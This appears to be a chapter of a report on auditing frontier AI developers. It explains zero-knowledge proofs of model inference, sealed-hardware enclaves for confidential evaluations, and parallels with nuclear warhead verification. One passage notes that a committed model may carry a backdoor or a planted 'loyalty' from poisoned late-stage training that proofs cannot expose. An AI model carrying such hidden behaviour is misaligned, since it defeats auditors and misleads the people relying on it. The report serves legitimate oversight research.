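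California's Act protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but it may not cover an employee who only explains to an evaluator how a monitor works or mentions an old test. The auditor's agreement with the company can cover such conversations. For METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information for an initial period of eight weeks. An auditor should get similar permission in writing, have the company send it to all staff before the first interview, and ask for a list of any subjects it excludes.

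## Proving what was computed without revealing the model

An auditor who re-runs part of a training run, or checks live answers against the inspected weights, needs a copy of the weights and a computer the developer doesn't control. With a cryptographic proof, the auditor needs neither. The developer does the computation and attaches a file showing that it was done correctly, which the auditor can check without seeing the weights.

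### Convincing an auditor who can't see the secret

Suppose a developer has a red ball and a green ball, and the auditor is colour-blind. The developer wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is red. The auditor holds both balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the developer is right every time. If they were the same, the developer would have to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance (1/2²⁰) of being right 20 times in a row.

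The auditor is now convinced but has learned nothing else. They knew each right answer before the developer gave it, so they could have written the whole conversation alone. Cryptographers define a *zero-knowledge proof* in much the same way, as one where the auditor could have produced everything they see without the secret. The other essential property is *soundness*, which means that an attempt to prove a false statement almost always fails.

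The developer can replace the auditor's coin tosses with hashes of its own earlier messages, because it is practically impossible to control how those hashes come out. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later, and if the file is also short, it is called a *zkSNARK*.

For a language model, the statement to prove is roughly the one that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives:

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*)

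*W* is the set of weights behind a published commitment, *x* is the prompt, *s* is a random seed that the developer didn't choose, *F* is the procedure that runs the model, and *y* is the answer. The auditor needs the commitment, the prompt, the seed, the answer and the proof. The developer still reads the prompt, as *NanoZK* (2026) points out about its own system, so a proof doesn't keep test questions secret.

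### One matrix multiplication

Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying *matrices*, which are tables of numbers. Let *W* be a layer's weights, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *X* be the activations that reach the layer, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer claims that the product *Y* = *WX* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Instead of repeating the multiplication, the auditor can choose a random list *u*, say (2, 3), and test whether:

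*W*(*Xu*) = *Yu*

*Xu* is (28, 38), and multiplying that by *W* gives (104, 236). *Yu* is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, *Yu* would have been (104, 239). When the auditor draws each number in *u* at random from two billion possibilities, a false product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

The check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix by the activations for 1,024 tokens takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check takes about 84 million, or about 800 times fewer.

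But the auditor still has to read *W*. The *sumcheck protocol*, which Solberg uses, avoids this. The auditor chooses a second random list, say (1, 2), and uses it to combine the two numbers in *Yu* into one: 1 × 104 + 2 × 236 = 576. Combining the rows of *W* in the same way gives (7, 10). The developer must now show that (7, 10) and (28, 38), multiplied entry by entry and added up, come to 576. It draws a straight line through each pair, 7 + 3*t* and 28 + 10*t*, and sends the auditor their product:

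*g*(*t*) = (7 + 3*t*)(28 + 10*t*) = 196 + 154*t* + 30*t*²

The auditor checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 196 + 380 = 576, then picks a random *t*, say 5. At *t* = 5 the two lines have the values 22 and 78, and their product, 1,716, matches *g*(5). A developer who lied about the total would have to send a false *g*. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of *t*, so a random *t* almost certainly exposes the lie.

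Each round halves the lists, so 13 rounds reduce 8,192 numbers to one. For *W*, that number (22 in the example) combines all the layer's weights, and the developer proves that it fits the commitment. A plain hash of the weights file wouldn't allow this proof, so proof systems use commitments made of many hashes. The number for *X* (78) becomes a claim about the previous layer, and this repeats back to the prompt, which the auditor knows.

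These messages leak a little information about the weights. Zero-knowledge systems hide that information with random masks, but Sable uses no masks. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would together reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

The steps between multiplications need a different method, because functions such as the one that turns scores into probabilities aren't simple sums and products. The developer looks up each result in a public table and proves that each input-output pair appears there. These extra steps make proving take far more computation than running the model. To prove a 32-billion-parameter model's run on one 16,384-token text, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion intermediate numbers and prove about 700 billion lookups.

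### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, zkLLM took under fifteen minutes to prove that an answer came from a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Later progress is hard to measure because each team uses its own model and hardware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* makes this point about two results. One, reported in 2025, took 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core. The other, reported in 2026 by a company called Attestable, reached 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on an H100 graphics chip. According to noze, as of 12 August outsiders couldn't re-run Attestable's benchmarks or review its proof system.

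Some of the progress reduced what auditors have to trust. Some older proof systems need a *trusted setup*, a preparatory step that produces secret numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so the developer mustn't run the setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted a DeepSeek model to a system that needs no such step and whose proofs stay the same size however large the computation. But in February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

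FlashProve brought the overhead down to less than a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, credits it to the company's Frontier Red Team and researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100.

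Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the developer first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. One commitment covers about 16 million requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the system's speed to three choices. The work depends on the 17 billion parameters in use rather than all 400 billion, the system proves requests in batches after the model has answered them, and it loads the weights onto the chip a few layers at a time. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes under four minutes. Proving one request at a time cuts the speed to 17 tokens a second.

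Solberg published Sable the same month. The two systems make different compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests | About 44 tokens a second for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
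| Size of proof | 19 MB per request | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token: the most likely one after the text | Every token of the reply, the random choices and the stopping point |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. The difference in coverage matters more to an auditor. According to Solberg, FlashProve has an option that checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each one to be the model's most likely token. The option doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

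Both length limits are too low for many frontier audits. A transcript of an AI agent that works for hours can easily run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### What the auditor still has to trust

FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Claude had helped build the system, and the team considered Claude's choices hard to audit by other means.

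The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of FlashProve, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee they match. The team supplies two programs for checking proofs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, which agreed on every test proof. The code is open source, so an auditor of Anthropic can inspect it and build the checker from it instead of accepting a finished program from Anthropic.

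A flaw in such software can let a dishonest prover pass off false statements as true. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports a flaw of this kind, since fixed, in a library for another proof system.

The need for exact arithmetic is a harder problem. The results of a model's ordinary calculations depend on the order in which chips add numbers, as the tests on live answers showed. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, which changes its answers. The most likely next token differs between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure is 13.7%, although its score on a broad knowledge test falls only from 83.2% to 81.8%.

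Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that these systems prove something about a different model from the one running. If a developer serves the ordinary model, and it agrees with the whole-number version on 93% of tokens, independently at each position, only about one 100-token reply in 1,400 would match throughout. An honest developer would then fail most strict checks. The developer could instead serve the whole-number version to customers, but then the auditor should inspect that version too.

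Song proposes keeping the ordinary model and proving that randomly chosen pieces of its computation are correct to within the expected rounding error. Each piece starts from the model's own recorded numbers, so small errors don't build up. The commitment also covers hidden system prompts and the sampling rule. But at the default settings, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds.

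### Asking for a few proofs

An auditor doesn't need a proof of every answer. If a proof takes 70 times as much computing as running the model, proving one request in 10,000 adds only 0.7% to the developer's computing. *IMMACULATE*, the scheme that makes providers commit to each answer's scores before they know about an audit, also reduced the service's capacity by less than 1%. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a sample of each computation. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee on each answer.

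Proofs make such samples much more informative. If a substitute model answers one request in a hundred, the statistical test described earlier needs about 5,500 answers to detect it 95% of the time, because the test also flags some of the right model's answers. If only the committed model can produce valid proofs, 300 randomly chosen answers are enough (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The developer must save every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will choose, and a missing proof must count as a failure. The calculation also assumes that the developer serves the exact version it can prove, since rounding differences would otherwise cause false alarms again.

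The auditor should also let customers choose some of the requests, or the developer might never have to prove the answers it gives to a particular customer.

### Proofs about audits and training

The same method can prove test results. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer runs a committed model on a dataset and packages the proofs with the resulting score. Anyone can then confirm that the model produced that score without seeing its weights.

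At FlashProve's speed, proving 12,000 test answers of a thousand tokens each would take one H100 about 30 hours. At the public chip prices that Solberg uses, proving 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents. Proving the same test on a 32-billion-parameter model would therefore cost about $190, while even a limited audit might cost $300,000 or more.

The developer could in principle also prove readings from inside the model, because a probe adds only one small sum to a computation that the proof already covers. The proof would show that the reading came from the committed weights and the auditor's prompts, so the auditor would no longer need the activations or have to trust the recording software. The audit described at the start uses 500 prompts of a thousand tokens each, which would take about 75 minutes to prove at FlashProve's speed. FlashProve's proofs currently concern tokens, so someone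 would have to extend the system to cover probe readings.

In ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any agreed calculation on the data or the model, and the developer returns the result with a proof. The team audited image classifiers and simple recommendation systems for copyright and censorship. ZkAudit hides the data and weights but not the model's design.

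Proving a frontier model's entire training run is far out of reach, and for language models, proofs of training have hardly gone beyond LoRA fine-tuning. FlashProve's proofs of a model's answers take roughly 70 times the original computation. If proofs of training did too, a run that occupied 10,000 chips for two months would take the same chips almost 12 years to prove. A final stage that took them six hours would need about two and a half weeks. That is a lot of computing but conceivable, and a developer could add a loyalty with little computing in some of the later stages.

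### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the developer's committed data gives a stated result under a stated computation. The committed model may still have a backdoor, and the developer can prove that the model produced both its normal and its sabotaged answers, because both come from the same weights. After an incident, the proof prevents the developer from denying that its committed model produced the harmful answer.

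A proof of training, like a re-run, remains valid even if the listed training documents are poisoned. The proof must also cover where the random numbers came from, as theoretical work on undetectable backdoors showed.

The auditor also has to choose the right property to prove. A developer could run ten safety tests, publish a valid proof of the best result and never mention the other nine. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set the measures and criteria themselves instead of validating ones the company has picked. Even then, a proof that a model refused 99% of the dangerous requests in a test doesn't show how it would respond to other requests. The proof also doesn't cover the filters and other models around it unless the developer commits to those as well.

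A proof also cannot show that no other model exists. Razzaq reports that Anthropic hopes regulators could use proofs to ensure that developers serve only approved models, and to confirm that chips are answering requests rather than training something new. A regulator would need independent counts of the chips and their working hours to do either. Song says the proofs in *FlashProve-Next* show possession of a suitable record of the computation and are "not about which GPU executed what". A developer could therefore hold valid proofs for every public answer while training a second model in another building.

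Within these limits, proofs can reduce what the auditor has to inspect. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible and commercially useful. Such a proof would let an auditor know whether customers are using the version that outsiders evaluated or a modified one to which the results no longer apply. Developers also have a reason to want it, since it could expose an insider who tampered with the deployed model.

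The auditor could then use every available tool to inspect one committed set of weights, instead of trying to inspect every server. In the earlier example, an audit that found 75% of planted faults had an effective detection rate of only 60%, because there was a one-in-five chance that customers used a different model. For answers that come with valid proofs, that rate returns to almost 75%. Raising it further would require better tools for finding faults in the weights.

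## Running the audit inside sealed hardware

Even with the newest systems, proving cryptographically that a model produced an answer takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer, and older methods took thousands of times as much. Sealed hardware can provide similar evidence with only a few percent more computing, if the auditor trusts the chip's maker. It can also hide the auditor's questions from the developer, which cryptographic proofs don't do.

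A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a sealed part of a chip that runs code the chip's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer".

### How attestation works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a chip can prove that it is genuine. The maker burns secret numbers into the chip during manufacture, and the chip derives a private key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a real chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with it, so anyone who reads the memory from outside gets only scrambled data.

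*Hardware attestation* is a signed report from the chip that identifies the code and data it loaded. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. In simplified form, the report is:

report = Sign(*k*, [*H*(software), *p*, *n*])

Here *k* is the chip's private key, *H* is a hash function, *p* is a public key the enclave has just created, and *n* is a random number from the auditor. Because the report includes *n*, the auditor knows it isn't a copy of an earlier report. The auditor then encrypts the test questions with *p*, so that only the enclave described in the report can read them.

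The hash is useful only if the auditor knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, all the software is open source and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, which engineers call a *reproducible build*. The auditor can then compile it and compare hashes, or ask someone else to. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed source, so both sides have to trust the chipmaker for those.

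### The steps of an audit

An audit in an enclave could run like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on what to compute and which result may leave the enclave, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refused.
2. One of them starts the enclave, often on a rented machine. Each requests an attestation report and checks it.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests.
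4. Both sides review and approve the code that will run.
5. The enclave runs the tests and releases the agreed result, with a signed report that includes hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions.
6. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the temporary memory key.

The enclave prevents the auditor from copying the weights and the developer from reading the questions, switching models halfway through or changing the score. The company that operates the machine can't do any of these things either, unless it colludes with the chip maker. Whoever started the enclave can still switch it off, so an auditor should report any run that the developer cut short.

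Step 4 is necessary because a test program could otherwise output the weights. But each side may want to keep parts of its code secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side black out some passages if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. For example, hidden code may multiply matrices but may not open a network connection.

The signed result identifies the weights the auditor tested, but the developer could still serve customers different ones. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in enclaves too. An enclave would start only if the hash of its weights matched the audited one, and each answer would come with a signed record tying it to the model and its audit score. This would also catch a developer who deployed the wrong version by accident. It would not cover requests that the developer answered outside the enclaves.

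### The cost of the first prototype

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which measured general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
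| Four cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores without an enclave, at the same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, with the uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Based on the prices in the table, running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on a graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, which is for a processor without an enclave.

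Generating 12,000 answers of a thousand tokens each, enough for one official AILuminate test, would take 75 days at 1.84 tokens per second. Schnabl and colleagues expected that using graphics chips with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about fivefold.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip with such protection. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a machine in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that nothing in the pilot was secret. The small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests.

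The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Loading the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The researcher could see the model's whole design, which a developer would normally want to hide. The pilot was therefore a better test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation than of whether an enclave could protect something valuable.

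Two larger trials followed in 2026. In June, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), writing for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave, describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Pour Demain used an open-source tool to record activations inside the enclave, so an auditor could obtain them without relying on the developer's recording software.

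Compared with runs outside an enclave using the same tool and settings, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in ordinary use and 33% while the tool was recording. The tool requires the processor to send the graphics chip its instructions one at a time, and the enclave encrypts all of this traffic. In another set of timings, recording inside the enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary use outside it, mainly because the tool was slow even without encryption.

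The other trial used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that two outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave in Google's cloud. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used reserved AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and its staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

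This kept the questions private even after use, but the trial fell short of its own design in three ways that matter to an auditor who distrusts the developer:

- Rebuilding the model from open-source components would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The attestation could show that this code hadn't changed, but not what it did.
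- Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but could not compile it and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to address these weaknesses and extend the method to clusters of machines, which the largest models need. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends to use the results to help develop voluntary standards.

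### Who the auditor has to trust

An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust the chip maker to keep its signing keys safe and to certify only genuine chips. If those keys leak, someone else could sign a false report that looks real. If a developer runs its models on chips it designed itself, the auditor has to trust the company it is auditing.

The software around the enclave also has to be sound. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in one such system, including eight that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. One lesson was that the attestation must cover everything that affects how the software runs, including its settings.

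Physical access to the machine is a greater concern. It lets an attacker cheaply defeat the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to research described in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025). SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories in response, but said their products aren't meant to withstand such attacks.

That position makes sense for a hospital that rents computers from a large cloud company, whose staff have little reason to attack their own machines. It helps an auditor much less when the developer owns the building. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the model and the data centre and verified the attestation, although Intel and Nvidia made the chips. Google probably had little reason to cheat in a pilot with a lightweight model, but a developer would have more reason to cheat in an audit that could block a valuable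 release.

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports two kinds of response from researchers. One is to put machines in enclosures that prevent or at least record physical attacks. The other is to measure activity from outside with sensors that don't depend on the chip's own reports. A simpler precaution is to run the audit in a data centre that belongs to neither side, as the 2024 pilot did. The developer would then have to let its weights leave its buildings, and the auditor would need to check that the data centre's owner had no stake in the developer.

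An auditor could also repeat the test on several makers' chips, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. Suppose three products each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that all three give a false result is about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³), but the chance that at least one leaks the weights or the questions is 14% (1 − 0.95³). Repeating the test therefore makes the result more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. The 1 in 8,000 figure is too optimistic, because the 2025 research affected several makers at once, so the failures are not independent.

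### Who supplies the measuring instrument

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this problem for decades. Under a disarmament agreement, a country (the *host*) may need to prove that an object it is about to dismantle is a real warhead. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its readings could also reveal the weapon's design. The inspectors can't fully trust a detector the host supplies, and the host may suspect that the inspectors' own detector is a spying device.

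The traditional solution is an *information barrier*, a device placed between the detector and the inspector. According to *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, the barrier must reveal only non-sensitive information, and that information must accurately reflect the measurement. For example, it might show a green light for a warhead and a red one for anything else. An enclave has to meet the same two requirements. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that inspectors could use such a device to collect secrets, and that the host could make it show a green light for a harmless object.

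*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier. Designers had found it hard to prove that their electronics contained no hidden switches. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around the 6502, an early home computer processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The chip's designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to sabotage it for that purpose. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and both its maker and its owner know that people use it to protect AI models.

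Random selection can reduce the need for trust. Suppose the host supplies 20 identical instruments, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and ten others to take apart. If the host has rigged one, the chance that the inspectors use it is 5%. Rigging more raises the chance that they use a rigged one, but also the chance that they find another among the ten, so the host's chance of having a rigged instrument used undetected never exceeds 5%. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged instrument when they took it apart.

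### A test that never records the secret

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston avoid most of the need for an information barrier by ensuring that the detectors never contain the secret information. Their test sends neutrons through a reference warhead and through the object under inspection, with a panel of detectors behind each. The neutrons leave bubbles in a material inside each detector, and people can count these bubbles later.

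The pattern of neutrons that pass through would reveal the design. Before the inspectors arrive, the host therefore loads each detector with enough bubbles to hide it:

preload = *N* − neutrons expected through the reference warhead

Suppose *N* is 5,000, and 3,000 neutrons should reach a particular detector. The host preloads 2,000 bubbles, so the final count is about 5,000. Every other detector also ends up at about 5,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a fake object lets through 3,600 neutrons at that point, the count is 5,600. Chance variation is only about 71 (the square root of 5,000), so the difference is obvious.

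A dishonest host could preload the fake's panel with 1,400 bubbles so that it also reached 5,000. To prevent this, the host has to prepare both panels before the inspectors randomly choose which one goes behind which object. If they swap the panels, the fake gives 5,600 and the reference gives 4,400. A cheating host therefore has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, or about 97% over five rounds (1 − 0.5⁵). Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence after five rounds slightly lower, at 95%.

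Calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) indicate that the test could reliably detect missing material without revealing anything about the weapon. Researchers later demonstrated the method in an experiment. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) explains that the detectors contain no electronics, so the host can't tamper with them electronically after the inspectors choose, and the inspectors can't use electronics to read the preload.

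The test shows only that two objects match. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses that every such measurement depends on the reference being genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) proposes choosing the reference weapon at random and using the place where it was found as evidence that it is genuine. For example, a warhead on a launch-ready missile is unlikely to be a fake.

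### What carries over to AI

AI auditors can use a hash to check whether two model files are identical, so they don't need the neutron measurements that nuclear inspectors use. But they have the same difficulty finding a genuine reference. Like the inspectors, an auditor could choose the reference at random instead of accepting a file from the developer, by picking a server while it is answering customers and hashing the weights it has loaded. The software that computes the hash would still have to be trustworthy.

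Physical measurement is the main part of nuclear inspection that doesn't carry over to AI. Inspectors can tell power-station fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched a country's uranium is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that they would find no physical trace in an AI data centre that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation.

Outside sensors can still provide some information. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed measuring chips' power consumption to classify roughly what the chips are doing. They thought outside measurements would resist some kinds of manipulation better than attestations from machines in a data centre that an adversary controls. Because the readings are coarse, they also reveal fewer commercial secrets. Publishing a sensor's design would help both sides check that it doesn't collect more than they agreed.

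At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed a test that wouldn't require new hardware. An auditor could fill a chip's memory with random data and ask for parts of it back. If the data fills all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory and the chip returns the requested parts promptly and correctly, that memory has no room for an undeclared model. The test doesn't cover chips the auditor doesn't know about.

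Random selection is harder to apply to AI hardware. An auditor could buy some of the same chips on the open market and have a laboratory take them apart, but nobody can examine 80 billion transistors as thoroughly as 4,200. Randomly choosing which of the developer's machines to use is still worthwhile, because a dishonest developer would have to tamper with many machines instead of one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors could learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the building's security systems. A developer could reasonably ask to limit what inspectors record.

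Auditors also have to use their inspection powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows countries to demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but none had taken place according to a 2021 source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The short-notice inspections required for an AAL-4 audit would do little to deter tampering if developers didn't expect auditors to carry them out.
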